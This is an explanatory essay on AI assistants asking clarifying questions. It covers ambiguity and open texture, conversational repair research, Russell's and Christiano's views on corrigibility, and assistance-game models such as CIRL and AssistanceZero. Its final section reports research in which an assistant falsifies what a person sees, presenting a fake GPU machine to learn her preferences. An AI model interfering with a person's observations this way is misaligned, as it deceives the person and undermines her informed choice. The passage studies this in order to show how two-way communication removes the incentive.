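# Clarifying questions as a remedy for ambiguous instructions, and their limits

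## Ambiguous instructions and what a clarifying question does

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks, before or during a task, to learn which reading of an instruction the person intends. These questions matter most when the assistant carries out tasks as well as answering queries, because acting on a misread instruction can destroy the person's files, whereas misreading a query produces a useless paragraph.

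Suppose a person tells an assistant to "clear out the old files in the shared folder." "Old" may mean files that nobody has edited for a year, or files that belong to finished projects. The two readings agree on much of the folder, such as notes from a project that ended three years ago that nobody has opened since. They disagree on other files, such as a contract template that a running project depends on but nobody has edited in over a year, or the final report of a project that closed yesterday. If the assistant goes by date when the person meant projects, it will delete the template and keep the report.

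The assistant here is an agent built on a language model. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. He describes language models as very large neural networks trained to predict the next word in a sequence. The assistant perceives the person's message and the contents of the folder, and it acts by moving, deleting or writing files, or by replying.

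The intent, written θ in formulas, is what the person wants from the instruction. The assistant cannot observe θ directly, so it relies on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible intents. For example, it might put most of the weight on "finished projects" and the rest on "untouched for a year". Nobody types such a distribution into a language model, so "belief" is best taken as a description of how strongly the model leans towards each reading. The assistant asks a clarifying question to try to improve its belief before acting on it.

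### Three kinds of gap

The word "old" makes the instruction ambiguous, meaning that the instruction has two or more readings that call for different actions. The person had one of them in mind, so it is enough to ask which one.

An instruction to "clear out" a folder is underspecified: it has one meaning but lacks a detail that the task requires. The person wants the files gone from the folder but hasn't said where to put them, and the bin and an archive drive are both possible. The assistant can ask for the missing detail. The distinction between underspecification and ambiguity isn't sharp, since one could equally say that "clear out" has two readings, "delete" and "archive". Madureira and Schlangen (2024) mention the two together as causes of clarification requests in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, a study of how people and models ask for clarification while following instructions.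 The distinction does help in wording the question. An assistant that has found two readings can offer both, while one that lacks a detail may do better to ask an open question.

Suppose the person has answered "finished projects", and the assistant reaches the folder of a project that ended in the spring but whose client has since asked about a second phase. The person may never have considered whether such a project counts as finished, and the office's use of the word doesn't decide it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) put it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be some object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's own example, someone says there is a cat next door, goes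 to look, and finds one, but the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People had never needed a rule for deciding whether such an animal was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which affects words like "heap" and "pink". A more exact rule can remove vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. "Old" is also vague, since it could mean eleven months or thirteen, but a cut-off date settles it, so for the assistant's purposes vagueness is another missing detail. No cut-off date would have helped with the project that may revive, because nobody knew beforehand that this kind of doubt would arise.

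Philosophers disagree about how much of language has open texture. Waismann thought most empirical concepts had it, even gold, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet emit a new sort of radiation. Many philosophers now answer that a word like "gold" picks out whatever nature gold has, and that science will settle the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics behind that answer, but they find Waismann's thesis intuitively correct for artefacts such as cars, chairs and houses. "Finished project" is surely more like "chair" than "gold" in this respect, since science can't settle whether a project is finished.

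*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the sharper complaint that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The assistant faces the same confusion in practice. When it cannot tell whether a project counts as finished, the person may have a view that the assistant does not know, or may have no view at all. The assistant asks the same question either way, but someone who has a view reports an intent, while someone who has none must decide on the spot, and the question may influence that decision.

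When new cases turn up, Shapiro and Roberts observe, a community can rule on them one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new words. People coined new words for kinds of "mother" once technology could separate the woman who produces the egg from the woman who carries the child. Likewise, the owner of the folder could rule that the project is finished, or invent a category, "dormant", with its own subfolder. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that how people classify things depends on their purpose. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. So the assistant's best question about the awkward project may be why the owner wants the clear-out. If the disk is nearly full, large videos from the spring should go whatever the client decides. If new colleagues cannot find anything, the folder of a project that may restart should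 probably stay.

A clarifying question helps only if the person has the answer or can produce one, and often they cannot. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with AI agents on software. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary, and 52% of the useful requirements that people added later could have been inferred from the project itself. In the paper's running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs already show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. The owner does not know this, so asking them would not reveal it.

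The shared folder could hold the same problem, such as a spreadsheet that no human has opened for years but that a billing program reads every night to get prices. If the assistant asks whether it can delete the spreadsheet, the person will say yes, so the assistant has to look for programs that use the file. Software projects probably contain more of this evidence than most office work does, so the 52% may not carry over, but the practice of looking first and then asking about whatever remains unclear should.

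### From noticing a gap to acting on the answer

Research on dialogue systems commonly divides asking for clarification into separate problems. Madureira and Schlangen sort earlier work into when to ask, what to ask about, and how to produce the request. An assistant with a real task also has one step before these and two after.

The assistant must first notice that the instruction is ambiguous. If it simply assumes "old" refers to the last-modified date, it will never think to ask, and its confidence will look the same as well-founded confidence. It must then decide whether to ask by weighing the harm of a wrong deletion against the nuisance of an interruption. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate this. Finally, it must choose a question. It could ask what "old" means, where the files should go, or only whether it may delete the contract template. Some of these answers would settle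 what to do with much more of the folder than others.

Requests for clarification also vary in wording. Madureira and Schlangen studied transcripts of a game in which one player describes a picture and the other, who cannot see it, rebuilds it from clip art. Most of the second player's requests for clarification were yes-or-no questions, but some were statements or commands. An assistant can likewise ask for clarification by saying "So I'll go by project", provided it waits for a reply.

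The assistant must also interpret the answer, which can have gaps of its own. "By project, but keep anything recent" explains how to sort the files but leaves "recent" undefined. Finally, the assistant must act on the answer. The question is wasted if the assistant is told "by project" and still sorts by date halfway through the folder.

People ask clarifying questions fairly rarely. Madureira and Schlangen cite frequencies from about 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation to 11% when one person is following another's instructions. Since ordinary speech is full of ambiguity, people must deal with most of it in some other way.

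### Alternatives to asking

The easiest alternative is to act on the most likely reading without asking. This is reasonable when the assistant considers one reading much more likely than the others, or when a wrong guess would do little harm. For example, an assistant told to delete two empty files has no need to ask which to delete first.

An assistant can also cover several readings at once. In the folder example, it could delete only the files that are old under both readings, which avoids the risk from the ambiguity but leaves part of the job undone. It could also provide two lists, one by date and one by project. Providing both versions works well for documents but not for actions, because a file cannot be both deleted and kept.

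The assistant can also take a reversible step: it moves the doubtful files to a holding folder, tells the person, and waits for an objection. This works like a clarifying question that the person has to answer only if the assistant guessed wrong. But silence may mean that the person agrees or that they never read the message. In a shared folder, the person who needs the template may be a colleague who never heard about the clear-out.

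Finally, the assistant can decline the task or the unclear part of it. Declining protects the files, but the person still has to do the work. It makes the most sense when a mistake would be permanent and nobody is available to answer a question.

### Why asking appeals to people who think about AI safety

One old worry in AI safety research is that a capable machine will pursue exactly the goal its makers gave it when they gave it the wrong one. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes the usual way of building AI as making machines that optimise and then giving them objectives. For that to be safe with very capable machines, someone would have to write down what humans care about, completely and correctly, and nobody knows how. Asking clarifying questions seems to avoid this problem. If the AI only has to do what a person means, it can learn that as the need arises, without first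 needing a full theory of human values.

Russell's version rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Russell writes that a machine that assumes it knows the true objective "will never ask whether some course of action is OK", and he calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid. He expects machines built on his principles to ask questions, ask permission when appropriate, do trial runs to see whether people like a plan, and accept correction.

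Russell applies this to orders as well. Harriet, stopped at a petrol station in the desert, tells her robot to fetch a cup of coffee, but the station has none. A robot that treats the order as a goal sets off for a town two hundred miles away and comes back ten days later. Russell instead treats the order as evidence of what Harriet prefers and of what she believes, which is that there is coffee nearby at a price she would pay. When that belief turns out to be false, the robot should go back and tell her. Questions are only a modest part of the scheme, though, because Russell expects machines to learn mostly from the vast record of what people do and write. The preferences they must learn cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so the machine still has an enormous amount to learn even though its designers don't have to write the theory down.

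Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sets a less demanding standard for alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined intent alignment as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". He counts an assistant as aligned even if it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, as long as it did so because it thought the person wanted apples. On his account, an aligned assistant also tries to judge correctly whether to ask first, though it can misjudge this and still be aligned. It bases that decision on its best guesses about how much the choice matters, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be.

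Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that rough knowledge of a person's preferences could be enough. He wants AI systems that help him correct their mistakes, stay informed about what they are doing, and "clarify my preferences". An assistant with only an approximate idea of a person's preferences can still work out that the person would like the approximation to improve. It would therefore tend to correct itself, so builders need only get "close enough" and don't need an agent that "exactly shares humanity's values". He presents this as an informal, simplified sketch. The essay also criticises the formal model behind Russell's approach. If a machine accepts correction only because correction serves the values it has inferred, Christiano argues, a slight error in those values could set it against the person. He would have it accept correction because the person wants it to.

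Neither Christiano nor *The limits of corrigibility*, an essay written in reply to his work, claims that clarifying questions remove the problem of human values. Christiano has said that "what a person wants" is itself an unclear expression, and that clarifying it is part of the problem. The essay argues that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this need grows as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. The folder example suggests why that might be right. An assistant handling a few files can describe every consequence and let the person choose, but when a decision's effects last for decades, it has to select which consequences to mention, and it cannot do that sensibly without some idea of what the person cares about.

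A person can misunderstand a clarifying question, even in the folder example. Sometimes the assistant may be drawing a distinction the person has no words for, but familiar words can also be misunderstood. Suppose the assistant asks, "Should I include inactive projects?" It is asking whether to delete them, but the person thinks it is asking whether to keep them and says yes. The answer looks like agreement, so the assistant deletes files the person wanted to keep.

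## How people repair misunderstandings in conversation

When the person answers yes to "Should I include inactive projects?" and the assistant misinterprets the yes, they have the kind of misunderstanding that people have with each other all day. People seldom remember these misunderstandings because they usually fix them within seconds. Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of everyday talk, use the term "repair" for the practices by which speakers notice and fix trouble in hearing or understanding.

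Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) gave the classic account in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, based on a large collection of taped conversations. They preferred the term "repair" to "correction" because much of what speakers fix isn't wrong. For example, speakers are repairing when they search for a forgotten name or restart a sentence that had no error, while plain mistakes often go unrepaired. Schegloff and his colleagues call the piece of talk that a repair deals with the "trouble source".

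### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Either the speaker or the listener can start a repair, and either can finish it. Suppose Ruth and Omar are clearing out an office. Ruth starts and finishes a repair herself when she says, "Put the blue, no, the green binders in the van." If she mumbles, Omar can start a repair by asking, "The what binders?", and she can finish it by answering, "The green ones." She starts one that he finishes when she says, "Give the keys to, oh, what's his name, the caretaker," and he says, "Lewis." Omar does both when Ruth says the van is coming on Thursday, he replies, "Friday, I think," and she agrees.

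Speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a pattern in conversation rather than anyone's wish. It arises partly because speakers can fix a slip mid-sentence or just after the sentence ends, before the listener has a chance to. Listeners also hold back. In one recording, somebody complains that "they stopped me from sellin cigarettes." The listener waits a full second before asking, "From selling cigarettes?", and the speaker changes it to buying. Listeners usually point out the problem this way and let the speaker fix it, even when they plainly know the answer.

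When listeners do correct someone outright, they tend to soften it, as Omar did with "I think", or make a joke of it. Schegloff and colleagues mention one apparent exception, which they had noticed but not studied systematically: adults correct children, and perhaps anyone still learning, fairly freely. Like an ordinary listener, an assistant that asks a clarifying question points out the part of the instruction that gave trouble, and the person fixes it.

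### When the reply reveals the misunderstanding

Omar can only ask for clarification when he notices that something is unclear. Suppose Ruth asks, "Is the printer going?" and he says, "Yes, I used it a minute ago." He was sure she was asking whether the printer works, so he had no reason to ask what she meant. But his answer shows Ruth how he understood the question, and she can say, "No, I meant, is it going in the van?" This is called third-position repair because the repair comes third, after the misunderstood remark and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

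Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, explains that people can repair misunderstandings because almost any reply shows how the listener took the previous remark. Speakers can therefore check whether they were understood without having to ask. In one of his recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing and says, "This, this, this." She tells him that she means the roads, not the shelters, and he starts again.

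Schegloff found that these repairs have a fairly fixed structure. The speaker usually opens with "no", may then reject the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters"), and goes on to the repair itself, often with "I mean". The repair can repeat the original more clearly, rephrase it, contrast it with the wrong reading, give examples or explain. Schegloff describes third position as the last systematic opportunity conversation provides for catching a misunderstanding, though later repairs do happen.

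An assistant that is confident but wrong won't ask a clarifying question, so only the person can spot the error. They can then correct it after seeing the assistant's reply, which is called third-position repair, but only if the reply reveals the misunderstanding.

### Repair in twelve languages

Much of this early work was based on English. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested whether its findings hold in other languages. They filmed families and friends talking in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language, and searched 48.5 hours of conversation for repairs started by the listener. They found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

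In every language, listeners used the same three formats. Say Ruth tells Omar, "Leave the keys with Marta at the front desk."

- **Open request.** Omar says "Huh?", which signals trouble without locating it, and Ruth has to say the whole thing again.
- **Restricted request.** Omar asks "With who?", and Ruth answers "Marta."
- **Restricted offer.** Omar asks "With Marta Silva?", and Ruth only has to say "Yes."

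These three made up 92% of cases on average, and most of the rest combined them. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* (Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield, 2013) lists 31 languages that have the word "huh" in roughly the same form.

People make the most specific repair request they can. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that listeners used an open request, such as "Huh?", about 39% of the time when nothing in particular had interfered with the talk. This rose to 76–78% when there was background noise, two people were talking at once, or the listener was busy doing something else. So people largely use "Huh?" when they caught too little to ask something more specific. If one attempt at repair failed, the next was usually more specific.

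This choice saves the other speaker work. "Huh?" takes Omar almost no effort but makes Ruth repeat everything, whereas if Omar makes the effort to ask "With Marta Silva?", Ruth can answer in one word. Dingemanse and colleagues used length to measure effort and found that as the listener's question got more specific, the listener's share of the exchange grew and the speaker's shrank. Together, the question and answer were about as long as the single remark they repaired, even though they took two turns. The researchers see some altruism here, since a selfish listener would say "Huh?" every time. Length is only a rough measure of effort, though, because a good guess takes thought as well as words.

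An assistant that replies "Could you clarify?" is in effect saying "Huh?", even though it received the whole message. If it instead asks "By old files, do you mean ones from finished projects?", it is making a restricted offer, proposing an interpretation that the person can confirm or reject in one word.

### Understanding well enough

People don't repair every misunderstanding, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain where they stop. Grounding is the process by which speakers establish that they understand each other. In Clark and Brennan's account, one speaker presents an utterance, and the other then accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply, or continued attention. People look for this positive evidence rather than assuming they were understood because nobody has complained.

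How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. For Clark and Brennan, both sides must believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". When callers to British directory enquiries got a telephone number from the operator, they read it back over 70% of the time, because one wrong digit makes a number useless. The two sides can also set different standards, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied. By the same reasoning, "clear out the old files" needs much stronger evidence of understanding than "list the old files", though "old" is ambiguous in both.

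Clark and Brennan add a principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had applied to how people refer to things. People try to minimise their combined work, from the first attempt at saying something to the point where both accept it. This helps to explain the preference for self-correction, since a repair by the listener usually takes extra turns. It also explains why sensible people give incomplete instructions. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, note that an instructor may reasonably leave out a detail if spelling it out would take more effort than answering a question about it. On this view, the owner of the shared folder wasn't careless, because the instructions were sufficient for a colleague who could ask questions.

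### Where understanding fails

Understanding can fail at several levels, and dialogue researchers usually follow a four-level scheme that Clark set out in the 1990s. Suppose Ruth calls across the office, "Take the plant to Lewis." Omar may be wearing headphones and not notice that she spoke, which is a failure of attention. He may notice but hear "plan", which is a failure of hearing. He may hear every word but not know which of the two plants she means, which is a failure of meaning. Or he may know which plant and which Lewis she means but not what she wants done, since the plant could be a present or Lewis could just be watering it until the move is over.

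Benotti and Blackburn (2021) describe the levels as a ladder in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*. Nobody can complete a step without completing those below it, so a fitting action is evidence that the lower steps succeeded. Suppose Ruth asks Omar to give Lewis a plant and ask him to water it. If Omar does so, Ruth knows that he heard her. If he can't, his clarification request tells her which step he is stuck on.

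Typing instructions removes most trouble with hearing, and an assistant always notices a message addressed to it. The remaining problems concern what the instruction means and what action the user intends. For example, an assistant can know every word in "clear out the old files" and still not know what to do with the contract template. Madureira and Schlangen place requests to clarify an instruction mostly at the level of intended action. When people give each other instructions aloud, other kinds of trouble remain. In one instruction-following corpus that Madureira and Schlangen cite, 22% of all clarification requests concerned intended action. Benotti and Blackburn found a larger share in another corpus and suggested several reasons, including that the two people had unequal roles, that both could see the results, and that the actions couldn't be undone, so they needed to be more certain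 before acting.

Asking a question at this level, such as "Which plant?", also implies that Omar is going to carry one. Madureira and Schlangen cite a warning from the roboticists Jackson and Williams that a robot's request for clarification can likewise suggest that it is willing to carry out an order, which is a problem if the order is wrong.

### Counting clarification requests

Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001), in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, examined about 150,000 words of dialogue from the British National Corpus and found that clarification requests made up about 4% of sentences in everyday conversation. The share fell to just under 3% when they included settings such as lessons and business meetings. The 4% fits the rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes if people say about 18 short sentences a minute, which seems plausible for friends chatting. Nearly half of the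 requests were to check what the speaker was asserting or asking. About 35% were about which words the speaker had used, and about 15% were about what a word or name referred to.

Purver and colleagues also show how a machine could mistake a user's clarifying question for an answer. A booking system asks a caller whether they want to travel via Paris or Amsterdam. The caller says "Paris?", wanting to hear more about that route, but the system treats this as their choice and posts the ticket.

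The largest of these counts comes from CoDraw, the clip-art game described earlier. In nearly 10,000 games, Madureira and Schlangen found 8,807 requests to clarify an instruction, which gives the 11% already quoted for people following instructions. In 59% of games the drawer never asked for clarification, and in the others requests made up 24% of the drawer's messages. In games with requests, the picture improved more in rounds where the drawer asked (by 0.59 points on a five-point scale) than in rounds where they didn't (0.43). That doesn't prove the questions helped, because drawers also did slightly more drawing in the rounds when they asked.

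Madureira and Schlangen then trained a model to predict, after each instruction, whether the human drawer would ask for clarification. Its average precision was 0.35, where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.11, the share of turns with a request. A related model that only had to recognise whether a message was a clarification request scored 0.99. Hiding the instructor's earlier messages barely affected the predictions, but hiding the drawer's earlier messages made them much worse. The model probably learned which players tend to ask, and little about which instructions are unclear.

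The model may have done badly because it didn't have to make the drawing moves itself. Someone who has to place the tree finds out that they don't know where it goes. In their 2024 study, Madureira and Schlangen therefore built a better model and trained some versions to predict the drawing moves as well. The table gives average precision for both tasks.

| Task | Onlooker | Also predicts the moves | Also detects the moves from before-and-after pictures |
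|---|---|---|---|
| When to ask | 0.38 | 0.38–0.39 | 0.41–0.42 |
| What to ask about, at turns where the human asked | 0.69–0.70 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.73–0.74 |

Taking actions barely helped models decide when to ask for clarification, and helped them somewhat more in deciding what to ask about. As expected, a model that had learned only to draw was on average slightly less certain about the objects that human players went on to ask about. But its certainty varied so much, both for these objects and for the others, that it was a poor signal for when to ask.

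The models were scored on whether they matched what one particular player did, but two good players can differ over whether an instruction is worth a question. Nobody measured how well a human onlooker would do. Madureira and Schlangen doubt that imitating recorded conversations is the right way to learn when to ask, and suggest judging a model by whether its questions improve the result. The models were also small and built for a single game, so we can't infer from their scores how often today's language models ask. The scores do suggest that transcripts are poor training data for this skill. A transcript records the questions players asked but not the doubts behind them, and it gives no sign of doubt when a player guessed instead of asking.

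### What a person delegating to an AI keeps

Ruth and Omar repair misunderstandings easily because they answer each other at once, can both see the binders, can correct a wrong guess in a few words, and have much the same idea of what a caretaker is.

A person who delegates to an AI can exchange quick turns with it only while they stay at the keyboard. Clark and Brennan compare media by what each makes difficult, and by their account chat is already slower than speech and has no nods or puzzled looks. Once the person walks away, the exchange becomes more like email, where resuming takes effort and a question may sit unread for hours. Repairs then seem to lapse more easily. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that people on the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes.

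They keep about half of the shared surroundings. Both can open the folder, and the assistant can read the dates on ten thousand files in the time it takes the person to find one. But the assistant doesn't know that the client rang yesterday, and the person doesn't see the assistant at work. The person is in much the same position as the instructor in CoDraw, who gets one look at the other player's canvas per game. One advantage of writing over speech is that the instruction stays on the screen, where either side can reread it. And since the assistant's effort is little burden to the person, it has less reason than Omar to say "Huh?"

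The most serious loss is easy correction. Third-position repair depends on a wrong reply doing no harm, which is usually the case in conversation because the reply is just talk. If an assistant responds to "clear out the old files" by deleting four hundred of them, "No, I meant finished projects" comes too late. The assistant can partly restore the chance for correction by stating how it understands the instruction and waiting before it acts, as long as the person is there to read it.

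An assistant trained on human writing uses the person's words fluently, and for most office work that is probably close enough to having similar concepts. But fluency can also hide a misunderstanding. Ruth found out that Omar had misunderstood her because his answer about the printer sounded odd. An assistant whose concepts differ from the person's may still give answers that sound normal, so the person has no reason to start a repair.

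## Why an assistant unsure of the goal would ask, and when it stops asking

If a misunderstanding gives the person no reason to start a repair, the assistant has to start it. A designer could give the assistant a rule such as "always ask before deleting a file", but it would then ask about an empty test file as readily as about the contract template, and it would still not ask before emailing the template to the wrong client. In assistance games, the formal model behind Russell's approach, the assistant asks when asking is the best way to get the person what they want, without any rule about asking.

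### The rules of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) named the game CIRL, and later papers call it an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. The flaw in using it alone is that a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's objective is always the human's reward, and it learns only what that reward is.

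The game has two players, the person and the assistant, and these parts:

- a set of states s, which for the shared folder would cover the files and the messages so far
- a set of actions for the person, such as typing a message, and another for the assistant, such as deleting a file or sending a question
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function R(s, p, a; θ), which scores the person's action p and the assistant's action a in state s, and which depends on the intent θ
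- a prior, meaning the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone has acted
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal. The model assumes that the person has a complete θ from the start, but the owner of the folder didn't have one for the project that might revive.

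Fern and colleagues had published a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, in 2014. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model for planning a series of actions when chance affects the results.) Fern's model tre

s the person as part of the environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player who can adapt to the assistant.

### Asking as one more action

Games in which two players each hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game is easier because θ is the only private information. It reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see everything, known as a partially observable MDP or POMDP, and the best play depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The reduced problem still had a set of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible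 intents. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed that exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The problem becomes simpler still if we fix a model of the person that gives, for each θ, how likely the person is to say or do each thing. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP in which θ is hidden. Shah and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

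Suppose an assistant is told to clear out the old files, and thinks "old" is somewhat more likely to mean "from finished projects" than "untouched for a year". It can delete by project, delete by date, or ask. A wrong guess would destroy either the final report or the contract template, while answering a question would take the person a few seconds. The assistant expects the answer to match what the person meant, so it could then delete the right files. Asking therefore has the highest expected reward, so the assistant asks.

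If the assistant were almost certain, or if the person could easily restore the files, the same comparison would favor going ahead. Questions appear in the program only in its list of available actions. Woodward and colleagues (2020) found something similar in practice when neural networks they trained on an assistance game developed ways of seeking information and answering questions.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

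In reward learning, the usual alternative, the system first learns a reward function from people's feedback and then acts on it. An assistant built this way has to ask all its questions before it starts, when it hasn't yet come across the contract template and has no reason to ask about it. In an assistance game, the assistant learns while it acts, so it can begin with the files that are old under both readings and ask about the template when it gets there.

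Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward learning in which people rate the system's replies. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it trains the system to produce a single reply that people rate highly. The benefit of a good question often appears only in the reply that follows it.

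Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed the two-stage approach as a game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. They proved that during deployment, when the robot gets no more evidence, it does best to act as if θ were the average of its belief. They also found that the human shouldn't simply demonstrate the task well.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1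 on the robot's.

In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples in total are worth the same as 51 of each item. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So people who know a machine is learning from them have reason to act differently, and a machine that interprets their actions as if they were alone can draw the wrong conclusion.

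### Assistants that learn from actions as well as words

A clarifying question is only one source of evidence about θ, and the assistant can often learn enough by watching the person. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that does this. For each goal the person might have, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant. It checks how well each plan fits what the person has done, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to give that instruction. It uses both results to calculate the probability of each goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

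The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household tasks. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
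|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human raters averaged 0.67 on the gem puzzles. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images, scored 0.29, though that is weak evidence about current models. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't have scored 1, because some puzzles didn't contain enough evidence to identify the goal.

CLIPS cannot ask about those puzzles. When the person tells it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to two of the possible gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work, which would require changing their planning method. To save computation, CLIPS chooses each action as if all its uncertainty were about to disappear anyway, and under that assumption it is never worthwhile to spend an action on gathering information. An assistant in an assistance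 game will ask only if it plans far enough ahead to use the answer.

AssistanceZero, a system by Laidlaw and colleagues, helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person knows what the house should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either one does so incorrectly. A standard training method, PPO, produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and it learned not to guess. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict rewards and the person's actions, and uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

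A simulated builder working alone took 200 actions and completed about 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the builder took 158 actions and about 80% of the house was completed, with the assistant building 27% of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than they did alone, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

This assistant cannot ask questions either, since it can only move, place blocks, break them or wait. But it accepts corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks. This is third-position repair without words, and it works because a wrong block is easy to remove in Minecraft.

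### Altering what the person sees

An assistant that needs to know a person's preferences but cannot ask may find worse ways to learn them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the players may see only part of the situation. In the paper's terms, an assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. An assistant can have reason to do this even when it shares the person's goals perfectly.

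In one example, a woman has to choose between two machines on a computing cluster to run a job. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) from AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and only a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant doesn't know which she prefers in either case. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Getting what she prefers is worth 1 point in her own choice now and 10 points in the assistant's later choice.

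Suppose both machines available now are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel. If the assistant shows her the true list, she picks her favourite brand and the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. If it has no idea which type she prefers, it will later choose correctly half the time, for an average of 5 points. If it changes the list so that one machine appears to have a GPU, her choice shows whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs. She may lose the 1 point now because she no longer knows which brand she is getting, but the assistant can be sure of the 10 points later.

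She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, for instance by picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she would have to ignore the machines in front of her, and she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies requires either this kind of behaviour from the human or interference from the assistant. This holds even if the assistant can send her any message, because she cannot reply.

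Their Theorem 5.3 shows that two-way communication removes the problem. If the human and the assistant can message each other freely, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant never interferes, and the human takes what she sees at face value and makes the choice she likes best. In the cluster example, the assistant could ask which type she prefers, and she could tell it.

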